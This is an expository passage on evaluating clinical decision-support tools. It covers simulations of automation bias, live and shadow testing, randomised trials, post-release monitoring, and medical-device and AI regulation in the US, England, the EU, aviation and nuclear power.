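The paper's abstract reports that a higher share, 92 percent, rejected unsafe advice. This includes doctors who did not stop the advice but asked for a second opinion, which would probably have corrected them. Doctors also wanted a second opinion in 40 percent of trials before they had seen any advice, so the unsafe advice did not prompt all of these requests. The abstract compares the 92 percent with 29 percent for safe advice, but the 29 percent counts only outright stops, so the fairer comparison is 83 percent with 29 percent.

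Even 83 percent may be an overestimate. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that extreme doses are easier to spot than subtle errors, and the doctors were under no time pressure. They also committed to a dose before seeing the advice. Karraz and Shahin cite an experiment in which committing beforehand reduced over-reliance, so a tool that shows its advice first might protect patients less.

The question about stopping a machine suits an automatic pump better than a tool that only advises. For advice, it is more useful to measure how far the doctor moved towards it:

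influence = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

Suppose a doctor plans a dose of 0.20, the tool advises 0.60 and the doctor settles on 0.28. The doctor has moved 0.08 of the 0.40 between the planned dose and the advice, so the influence score is 0.2. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in this score between safe and unsafe advice. Doctors who would have stopped a dangerous recommendation may therefore still have shifted their own dose towards it. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, which would give a colleague the chance to correct the dose.

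Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of the doctors. After unsafe advice, these doctors looked more at the AI screen but not significantly more at its explanations, and they did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor to investigate. Explanations are a weak safeguard if doctors don't look at them more when the advice is dangerous.

In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors changed their minds and accepted advice they had been about to stop. Two out of 38 is too few to estimate how often this happens, but testing doctors alone would not have revealed it. *Human-AI teaming* describes a simulation with whole teams, in which 180 intensive care staff worked in groups of four with an AI agent to treat a simulated patient.

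Developers have to adjust simulation results for a real tool's rate of unsafe advice before applying them to a ward, because a third of the advice in this study was unsafe. If a real tool gave unsafe advice in 5 percent of 1,000 recommendations and doctors behaved as they did in the study, they would stop about 41 of the 50 unsafe recommendations and let nine through. They would also stop about 275 of the 950 safe ones, nearly seven for every unsafe one they stopped. If rarer errors made them less suspicious, they would stop fewer of both.

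### From the finished tool to live use

For final validation, the team freezes the design and tests the finished tool with people who represent all its users. Regulators have their own rules for this test. The participants should include new starters and night staff, and should have only the training that the service will really provide. Evaluators examine each serious error to find out what in the design led to it. They cannot learn much from the error rate, because the groups are small. If 15 handlers complete a critical task without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 18 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence limit:

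1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

In silent running, or shadow mode, the software analyses live cases, but its output doesn't affect anyone's care. The team can use it to measure things that a small test cannot, such as the number of false alerts per shift, how often the software fails, and how the time of each hidden alert compares with the time of the handler's decision. A month is long enough to count false alerts, but may be too short to measure sensitivity precisely. A service with two cardiac arrests a day would have about 60 in a month, so a measured sensitivity of 85 percent would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. Before starting, the team has to agree what to do if it finds that the hidden software flagged a patient whom the staff missed.

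In a small live evaluation, a few people use the tool for decisions about real patients. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out what researchers should report about such a study. The guideline is known as DECIDE-AI, and 151 experts from 18 countries contributed to it. It has 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI, and is meant to improve reporting on whether the tool is useful at small scale, whether it is safe, how people work with it, and what a larger trial would need. Researchers who follow the checklist, reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, describe the intended users and how the tool will fit into the patient's care.

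DECIDE-AI treats users as participants in the study, because a tool may work well for experienced staff and badly for others. A comparison group is optional at this stage, since these studies are usually too small to show that a tool is effective. The experts disagreed about whether developers may change the tool during the evaluation. Vasey and colleagues see advantages in early changes, provided that the developers make them safely, report them, and stop changing the tool before a larger trial.

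DECIDE-AI has no item on users' trust or on whether they can interpret the output, because the experts knew of no generally accepted way to measure either. Complying with DECIDE-AI also doesn't guarantee that a study is good. For example, researchers who have not studied how users' performance changes with experience can satisfy the item on this by saying so and giving a reason.

Live use also lets observers see the tool alongside everything else that competes for the user's attention. Richardson, Feldstein and colleagues (2019) tested two tools this way in *Live Usability Testing of Two Complex Clinical Decision Support Tools* and noted that developers rarely do so.

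### Controlled trials

Good results in earlier tests do not guarantee that patients will benefit. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data but made outcomes worse when hospitals used it. A randomised trial is the most reliable way to find out whether a tool helps patients.

Lam, Cheung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice*, found 39 such trials published up to July 2021. AI tools outperformed usual care in 30 of them. But 23 were single-centre trials and 11 had fewer than 100 participants, so the high success rate may partly reflect favourable settings or unpublished failures.

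Of the 39 trials, 36 compared the tool with standard care. This design tests the model, screen and training as one package. If the package works, nobody can tell which part helped, and if it fails, as in Copenhagen, the reason may be unclear. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording what users saw and did, as well as the outcome. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, CONSORT-AI, the reporting guideline for AI trials, covers how people interact with the AI, the skills users need and the analysis of error cases.

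Some services cannot randomise and instead compare the periods before and after they introduce a tool. *Deployment of a human centred clinical decision support system for pulmonary embolism* (2024) describes such a study at two hospitals, with the six months before the tool's introduction as the control. In this design, a new guideline or a change in staffing during the study can be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

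### Does human factors work produce better tools?

None of these tests shows whether the analysis was worth doing, because that requires comparing a tool designed with human factors methods to one designed without them. Salwei, Carayon and colleagues (2021), in *Usability Barriers and Facilitators of a Human Factors Engineering-based Clinical Decision Support*, describe the evidence on the impact of these methods as limited. They interviewed physicians who had taken part in one of the few direct comparisons, a simulation at an American teaching hospital.

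The tool, PE-Dx, helps emergency physicians decide whether a patient with a suspected pulmonary embolism needs a scan, a blood test or no further tests. Its designers analysed the work system, held design sessions and focus groups, and checked the design against established principles. PE-Dx applies two published scoring rules rather than AI, and fills in some of the data from the patient's record.

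Thirty-two physicians worked through five written cases using MDCalc, a popular website that offers the same scoring rules. About a week later, they worked through five similar cases using PE-Dx.

| Measure | MDCalc | PE-Dx |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate decisions | 84% | 94% |
| Average time per case | 117 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Average clicks per case | 16 | 18 |
| Followed the recommended order of steps | 51% | 98% |

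The physicians also reported a lower workload with PE-Dx, and 28 of the 32 preferred it.

All the physicians used the website before PE-Dx, so practice may explain some of the improvement. PE-Dx could also read the patient's record, which the website could not, and a conventionally designed tool with the same access might have produced much of the same improvement. The researchers judged decisions against the clinical guideline that PE-Dx follows, so its advice was correct whenever its data were correct. The comparison therefore shows how physicians performed with good advice, but it gives almost no evidence of how they would handle bad advice. In one case, a physician entered wrong data that changed the recommendation, then made an inappropriate decision.

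The hospital then put PE-Dx into use. In a survey by Salwei, Hoonakker and colleagues (2022), its emergency physicians rated the tool as highly usable but seldom used it, partly because it did not fit into their workflow (summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Usability of a human factors-based clinical decision support in the emergency department*). HIP, a research programme at the University of Wisconsin, reports that the physicians agreed that diagnosing pulmonary embolism was a major problem and that risk scores could help. Indifference to the problem is therefore unlikely to explain why they seldom used the tool.

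This result is awkward because a human factors analysis is supposed to get workflow right. The simulation could not have revealed the problem, since the researchers told participants to use the tool. On a real shift, a physician has to remember the tool exists and decide opening it is worth the interruption. The experiment is reasonable evidence that human factors methods can produce a tool that works better when people use it, but not that people will use it. It also involved fixed rules, so developers of AI tools cannot assume the same benefit when the quality of the advice varies from case to case.

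### Would another team find the same problems?

Critics of human factors methods object that the results depend on who does the analysis. The three main methods leave analysts different amounts of freedom. SHERPA uses fixed error types, so two analysts who start with the same task breakdown should consider similar errors, though they may disagree about which are credible. STPA's questions are fixed too, but the answers depend on how each analyst draws the control diagram. FRAM probably leaves the most room for disagreement, because analysts choose which functions to include and which variations matter. These expectations are based on the methods' procedures, and actual agreement may depend more on the analysts' training and knowledge of the work.

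A team can check the reliability of its own analysis by having two analysts work separately. Suppose that one finds 20 problems and the other finds 15, including ten that both found. Together they have found 25 different problems, and they agree on 40 percent of them. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two overlapping samples, and the same calculation gives a rough idea of how many problems exist in total:

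(20 × 15) / 10 = 30

About five problems would then remain undiscovered. The formula assumes that the analysts worked independently and that every problem was equally easy to find. In practice both analysts tend to find the obvious problems, so the true total is probably higher.

Agreement doesn't prove that the analysts are right, because they may all overlook the same things. The team should also compare their predictions with the errors users make in simulations, counting both the errors the analysts missed and the predicted ones that never occurred. Some disagreement is legitimate. In the sepsis simulation, doctors with identical information chose widely different doses before they saw any advice. If experts do the job differently, analysts who interview different experts will describe different work, and the team needs all of their descriptions.

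### Cost and incomplete foresight

Cost is harder to assess, partly because researchers often leave it out. DECIDE-AI omits two proposed items on health economics, which many of its experts considered a separate matter, so a study can meet the guideline without reporting costs. Awad and colleagues note that hospitals often design decision support in projects with little time or money. They softened some of their guideline's firm recommendations into principles because designers could not always follow them with existing software.

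The strongest argument for paying for this work is that skipping it also costs money. Press, McCullagh and colleagues (2015), in *Usability Testing of a Complex Clinical Decision Support Tool*, observe that hospitals often install decision support without usability testing and that few clinicians then use it. This supports testing but does not measure the savings. A manager can still calculate how much the analysis would have to reduce the chance of failure to pay for itself, though nobody can promise that reduction in advance. To take invented figures, if the analysis costs £40,000 and a failed installation would waste £400,000, a reduction of 10 percentage points would cover the cost, even without counting harm to patients.

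Analysts cannot foresee everything, so the practical approach is to treat their analysis as a set of predictions and keep checking them. Several experts consulted for DECIDE-AI wanted researchers to do the human factors evaluation before clinical use and report it separately. Vasey and colleagues replied that even a robust evaluation beforehand will not reliably identify every problem that arises in live use, so researchers should continue it once real patients are involved. PE-Dx's designers, for example, had studied the work carefully, but that was not enough to get the tool used.

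### What to monitor after release

Some checks need only the software's logs. While modifying another pulmonary embolism tool, Khan, Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Provider Adoption With Adaptive Clinical Decision Support Surveillance*, tracked its trigger rate, the share of all visits in which the tool appeared, and its adoption rate, how often clinicians completed it. A high trigger rate with low adoption suggests that the tool interrupts people too often. Evaluators can learn from such figures within weeks that staff are ignoring a tool, but not whether its advice or the staff's decisions were right.

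Someone should review a sample of cases, including some in which the tool raised no alert. For the call handler's tool, the reviewer could compare ambulance crews' records of cardiac arrests with the calls that produced no alert. The team should also log how long users take to respond, which advice they override and how often the tool is unavailable. Repeating a few interviews should help the team find the reasons for any change.

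Tools based on large language models need closer attention, because a supplier can change their behaviour with an update. Suppose that an emergency department uses a language model to read the doctor's notes and suggest diagnoses. On a fixed set of 500 test cases, the old version makes 50 serious errors and the new version makes 30, so the update looks like an improvement. But only 12 of the 30 are errors that the old version also made. Doctors have learned where the old version goes wrong and catch 80 percent of its errors, but they catch only 30 percent of the 18 new ones. The number of errors that get past the doctors is:

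- Old version: 50 × 0.20 = 10
- New version: (12 × 0.20) + (18 × 0.70) = 15

With these invented figures, the more accurate model leads to more wrong decisions, at least until doctors learn what errors it tends to make. A hospital therefore has to find out how many errors the new model makes and which of them are new. Doctors may also check answers less if the new version stops indicating uncertainty, or stop reading them if they get longer. A language model can answer the same case differently each time, so the team should run each test case several times.

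The hospital can make this manageable by requiring the supplier to announce updates and keep the old version available until the tests are finished. It should also record which version produced each piece of advice. DECIDE-AI defines a version as the state of all the system's components at one point in time, so changing the hospital's standing instructions to the model creates a new version even if the model stays the same.

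Other changes can also invalidate earlier findings:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat first |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or instructions | Users recognise the tool's typical errors | The fixed test cases, then a short simulation that includes the new errors |
| New alert threshold | Users can cope with the number of false alerts | Silent running, then observation of how users respond |
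| New user group | Users know enough to question the advice | Interviews and a simulation with that group |
| Lower staffing | Users have time to check and a colleague to ask | Observation and timing on a busy shift |

Changes in staffing are easy to overlook because the software stays the same. In the sepsis simulation, junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70 percent of trials and senior doctors in 28 percent. If a hospital removed the senior doctor from the night shift, its junior doctors would lose a safeguard they rely on heavily, and testing the model would not reveal the loss.

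The team should repeat as much of the analysis as the change requires. A clearer button label may need only a quick check with three users, whereas a new user group may require new observations and a new list of likely errors. Before release, the team should set limits, such as a maximum number of false alerts per shift, and reopen the analysis if the tool exceeds them, even if nobody has announced a change. The person responsible for the list of assumptions needs the authority to switch the tool off or restore the previous version while the team investigates.

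## What do standards and regulators require?

None of the regulators covered here requires a complete human factors analysis of every decision-support tool. Medical device regulators expect manufacturers to study users and tasks and then test the finished interface, but some tools fall outside their rules.

The rules also differ in how binding they are. A law binds everyone it covers. A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory, though following it is often the easiest way to show that a product meets the law. Guidance sets out what a regulator expects, but a developer may use another approach that satisfies the law.

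| Document | Version | Force | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62366-1, on the usability of medical devices | 2015, amended 2020 | Voluntary standard | From first concept to final evaluation |
| ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices | 2019 | Voluntary standard | The device's whole life |
| US guidance on human factors in medical devices | August 2026 | Guidance | Development |
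| US guidance on human factors in marketing submissions | May 2026 | Guidance | Application to sell the device |
| US guidance on clinical decision support | January 2026 | Guidance on what the law covers | Before the other US documents, to decide whether the tool is a device |
| DCB 0129 and DCB 0160, on health IT in England | 4.2 and 3.2, both 2018 | Health and care bodies must have regard to them | Development (0129), deployment and use (0160) |
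| EU AI Act | 2024, with later dates for high-risk duties | Law | Development and use |
| European aviation guidance on machine learning | Issue 2, 2024 | Guidance | From the concept of operations onwards |
| NUREG-0711, on nuclear plants | Revision 3, 2012 | Guidance for the regulator's own reviewers | From planning to operation |

### IEC 62366-1 and ISO 14971

Under IEC 62366-1, the manufacturer starts with a use specification, which describes the device's medical purpose, the patients, the users, the place of use and how the device works. For the call handler's tool, the specification would cover the handlers' training and the noise of the control room.

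The manufacturer then identifies which interface features affect safety, what errors users could make and what hazards could follow. It turns these into hazard-related use scenarios, which are sequences of tasks that could lead to harm. In one such scenario, an alert appears, the caller says the patient is breathing, and the handler dismisses the alert. At the end, the manufacturer tests either all of these scenarios or a selection based mainly on how severe the harm could be.

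Manufacturers do formative evaluations during design, as often as necessary, to find weaknesses in the interface. They then do a summative evaluation of the final interface to provide evidence that people can use it safely. A manufacturer can't properly skip to the summative evaluation, because the scenarios it must test come from the earlier steps.

ISO 14971 covers the rest of the risk process. The manufacturer estimates each risk, decides whether it is acceptable, controls it, and keeps collecting information after release. Safer design comes first among the controls, then protective measures, then warnings and training. The risk analysis draws on the use scenarios, and the summative evaluation helps show whether the controls work.

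The standard defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, which is hard to apply to human error. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) points out that the probability of a use error is very difficult to determine, and that many errors are found only by watching people use the device. The FDA therefore treats severity as the better guide to which errors to design out.

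Both standards are voluntary, but the Johner Institute, a consultancy, lists them among the standards that FDA recognises. The EU's Medical Device Regulation is binding. It requires manufacturers to reduce risks from a device's ergonomic features and the environment where it is meant to be used, and to consider users' knowledge and training.

IEC 62366-1 requires work before the design is fixed, but that work centres on the interface. A manufacturer could write a use specification that satisfies the standard without finding out that managers reward short calls, or that handlers ask fewer questions when no alert appears.

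### FDA's human factors guidance

FDA's process is similar. The manufacturer identifies use-related hazards, reduces them, and then shows through validation testing that the final design supports safe and effective use. Much of this depends on identifying critical tasks, which are those that could cause serious harm, including compromised medical care, if done wrongly or not at all.

FDA recommends several ways to find these tasks early. In a contextual inquiry, for example, an analyst watches people use a similar product in their real workplace and asks why they do what they do, which can reveal problems with workload and workflow. FDA also gives a short example of a task analysis for a blood glucose meter. The last two steps are interpreting the reading and deciding what to do next, so a manufacturer who follows the example has to analyse the user's decision as well as how they operate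 the meter.

FDA guidance covers organisational factors less fully. It divides human factors into users, use environments and user interfaces, and its examples of difficult environments include poor lighting, noise, clutter and moving vehicles. Staffing levels and fear of blame have no separate heading, so an analyst could follow the guidance carefully and still miss them.

Manufacturers can also overlook workarounds by classing them as "abnormal use", which FDA does not expect them to control. In 2016 the term meant intentional behaviour that was violative, reckless or sabotage. FDA revised the guidance in August 2026. According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, abnormal use now means a deliberate violation of normal use that no further reasonable interface design could control. The nurses who gave drugs before a prescription broke the rule deliberately, but a pump with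 an override and a reminder could have accommodated them, so a manufacturer should not class their behaviour as abnormal use.

The revision made few other substantive changes. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) describes it as aligning definitions with current standards while keeping the core expectations the same.

A final validation test is a poor substitute for earlier formative evaluation. If a manufacturer skips formative evaluation and the validation test then reveals design flaws, FDA says the test "essentially becomes a formative evaluation". The manufacturer would have to fix the flaws and validate the design again. FDA also warns that a test can miss problems if its participants are unusually well trained or careful. This is all advice, but the Quality Management System Regulation is binding, and it requires manufacturers of certain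 devices to verify and validate their designs and to document changes.

### What FDA reviewers see

A second guidance document covers which human factors information a manufacturer should include in a marketing submission. FDA has applied it since 1 August 2026. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, notes that manufacturers had not always known which devices needed human factors testing in their submissions. FDA staff explained the new system at a town hall event, FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). It has three categories:

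| Category | Typical case | What the manufacturer submits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A modified device with no change to its interface, users, uses, surroundings, training or labelling | A conclusion and a short summary |
| 2 | No critical tasks, or good reasons why FDA does not need new validation results | A detailed rationale |
| 3 | Critical tasks that call for new validation results | A full report, including the early analyses, the use-related risk analysis and the validation test |

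In FDA's examples for an implanted infusion pump, a larger drug reservoir belongs in category 2 because the doctor programs the pump in the same way as before. Replacing the pump's monochrome screen with a colour touchscreen belongs in category 3 because this affects critical tasks on a complex device with a history of use errors.

In the category 1 example, a manufacturer improves the algorithm in software that detects gut lesions but does not change the interface. FDA staff explained that a short summary and a statement justifying why the change does not affect human factors are enough. This example is more troubling for AI because the new version may make errors that doctors have not learned to catch.

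The categories determine only what FDA receives. Andrea Fiala of FDA's human factors team confirmed at the event that they do not lower the standard of testing. The manufacturer may therefore still need to test the update, but outside reviewers might not see that testing. A hospital that receives such an update should ask the manufacturer how it tested the new version with users.

### Tools that fall outside device regulation

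All of this applies only if the tool is a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how FDA interprets a law of December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, which excludes some decision-support software from the definition. To qualify, the software has to meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
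- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Similar tools can be classified differently because of small differences in how they are used. These examples come from *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the full text by the consultancy Innolitics.

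| FDA does not regulate, or does not intend to enforce the rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Ranks treatment options from a recorded diagnosis of glaucoma | Ranks possible diagnoses from a medical image |
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts from the same data whether they will occur in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
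| Flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug | Alerts staff to possible sepsis or stroke |

The tools in the left column must also meet the remaining criteria. In the second and third rows, the software gives a single answer instead of a list of options. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for such tools if only one option is clinically appropriate. The National Law Review points out that FDA has not explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

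The cardiac arrest alert from Copenhagen would probably count as a device in the United States, because it detects a life-threatening condition and prompts an urgent response. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when people have no time to consider other information, so it does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion.

That reasoning is sound, but people with more time will not necessarily rely on their own judgement. The physicians in the Pakistan trial averaged more than 12 minutes per case and still did worse when the advice contained errors. Professionals may accept a tool's advice without reviewing it, even when the tool gives them everything they need to do so.

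FDA recommends that developers describe the tool's inputs, how they built and validated it, and any missing patient data. In one FDA example, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device because it doesn't show which variables influenced the suggestion and omits other information. This rewards developers for disclosing more information, which analysts can use. But the criterion is about what the software is intended to enable, and FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to find out whether they have met it.

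A developer whose tool meets all four criteria doesn't need to send FDA a human factors report, and the device guidance doesn't apply. A hospital that buys the tool should ask what user studies the developer has done, and be ready to do its own.

### Health IT in England

In England, DCB 0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT, and DCB 0160 applies to the organisations that deploy and use it. Both cover clinical decision-support systems, whether or not they use AI.

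Under DCB 0129, the manufacturer must run a risk management process in proportion to the risk, appoint a clinical safety officer and keep safety documents, mainly a hazard log and a report that sets out the safety case. The officer, currently a registered health or care professional, reviews the risks and signs off the system as safe for clinical use. Under DCB 0160, the health organisation assesses the risks in its own setting and keeps its own documents.

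For a call handler's tool in an English ambulance service, the manufacturer would have to consider what happens if the server fails without warning, and the service would have to consider a night shift with only one experienced handler on duty. This division is sensible because the manufacturer can't know every rota and the service can't inspect the model's training data, but it works only if each side tells the other its assumptions. For example, if the manufacturer assumes that a supervisor will be available to settle doubtful alerts, the service needs to know that before it cuts supervisors.

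NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions of both standards, which means taking them seriously but is weaker than a duty to comply. Since July 2025 the law has allowed new information standards to carry a duty to comply, and since February 2026 that duty has been able to extend to IT suppliers. Future versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 are likely to use these powers.

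NHS England also held 11 focus groups in 2025. All of them identified AI governance as a gap, and the groups considered current compliance checks insufficient. A public consultation followed and closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. The consultation's direct question about AI was whether to extend the implementation guidance to AI-enabled technology. NHS England put this question in a different section from those most likely to change the requirements themselves, so the new material on AI may be advisory rather than mandatory.

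DCB 0160 covers the work system more directly than the device standards do, because the organisation has to examine its own use of the tool. But clinicians could fill in a hazard log without watching anyone work. The clinical safety officer's signature does not show that handlers can catch a wrong alert, and the quality of the analysis depends heavily on what the officer asks to see.

### The EU AI Act

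The EU AI Act's main requirements apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatch. The Copenhagen software fits that description. A system can also be high-risk through EU product safety law, and the Act, as adopted in 2024, covers many medical devices that use AI in this way.

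A listed advisory tool is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does a narrow procedural task and does not materially influence the decision. A developer would struggle to argue this for an alert whose whole purpose is to change what a dispatcher does.

Article 9 requires the provider, usually the developer, to manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. If a service installed the alert to help handlers and then used it to decide which calls they could end early, this could be foreseeable misuse. The provider must also consider the knowledge and training it can expect users to have, and the "presumable context" of use.

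This duty requires the provider to start early, and a single test before launch would not meet it. But the Act does not prescribe how the provider should learn about the context. A provider could make many assumptions about it without visiting the workplace, and might not discover until after launch that the alert covers part of the national priority index.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge have to be able to:

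- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias, especially if the system gives recommendations
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene or stop the system safely

The first sentence of the article requires oversight to be effective, so a provider needs to do more than describe automation bias in the manual. Being aware of a bias doesn't prevent it, as the trained physicians in Pakistan showed. One reasonable way to demonstrate effective oversight would be a simulation with planted errors, though the Act does not specify one.

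Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers before introducing the system at work. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

The deployer also has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A handler who is allowed to override an alert but expects a reprimand for doing so has little real authority. The Act doesn't set a minimum time for checking or a maximum number of alerts per shift, so a deployer will need observation or simulation to find out what its staff can manage.

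Article 27 adds a duty for public bodies and some other organisations that deploy systems listed in Annex III. Before first use, they must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and describe the processes in which they will use it. A public ambulance service could base that description on a task analysis. But the developer may have finished the design by then, so the service may be able to change only its training and procedures.

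Legislators have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered through product safety law, partly because technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed the European Commission's first deadline of April 2025, and the first draft to reach public enquiry, in October 2025, dealt with quality management. A developer who follows a standard can presume that the product meets the matching parts of the Act, but only once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Teams that start designing now therefore have to work from the Act's articles.

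### Aviation and nuclear power

Aviation guidance goes further into how people and software share the work. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning applies to systems that assist people or team up with them. An applicant identifies every type of user, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. The applicant then lists each user's goals and main tasks with the system, and describes how the work is divided between the user and the system. These steps are part of the concept of operations, so they come before the detailed design.

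Other objectives require applicants to consider what explanation a user needs and when, how the system supports the user's awareness of the situation, and how the user and system communicate. More human factors objectives apply as the software takes on a larger role. A tool that only presents information has fewer new objectives to meet and is governed more by aviation's existing rules for cockpit and workstation design.

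A test with a few pilots at the end of development would leave most of these EASA objectives unmet. The objectives are still guidance, but in November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI, with acceptable ways to comply.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the most complete model of a human factors programme. Its staff use NUREG-0711 to review how an applicant has designed the parts of a nuclear plant that people operate. The review covers 12 elements:

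| Phase | Elements |
|---|---|
| Planning and analysis | Programme management, operating experience, function analysis and allocation, task analysis, staffing and qualifications, important human actions |
| Design | Interface, procedures, training |
| Checking | Verification and validation |
| Implementation and operation | Checks on the system as built, monitoring of human performance |

Half of the elements cover planning and analysis. Reviewers look at what went wrong in earlier plants, what people and automation should each do, and how many qualified staff the work needs. Because reviewers assess each element, an applicant can't make up for missing planning or analysis with a good simulator result. Procedures and training also count as parts of the design, whereas a hospital may leave them to whoever installs the software.

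NUREG-0711 does not bind applicants, who can propose another method. The binding rules are broader and require some applicants to provide a control room that reflects state-of-the-art human factors principles. NUREG-0711 predates modern machine learning, so it gives no specific guidance on a model whose errors change after an update.

Few developers of decision-support tools could afford a programme on this scale, and most don't need one. An ambulance service could still follow the programme's order of work. Before a developer designs the alert, two people could ask other services how similar tools have failed, decide which checks the handler should do, and work out whether a night shift has enough staff to do them.
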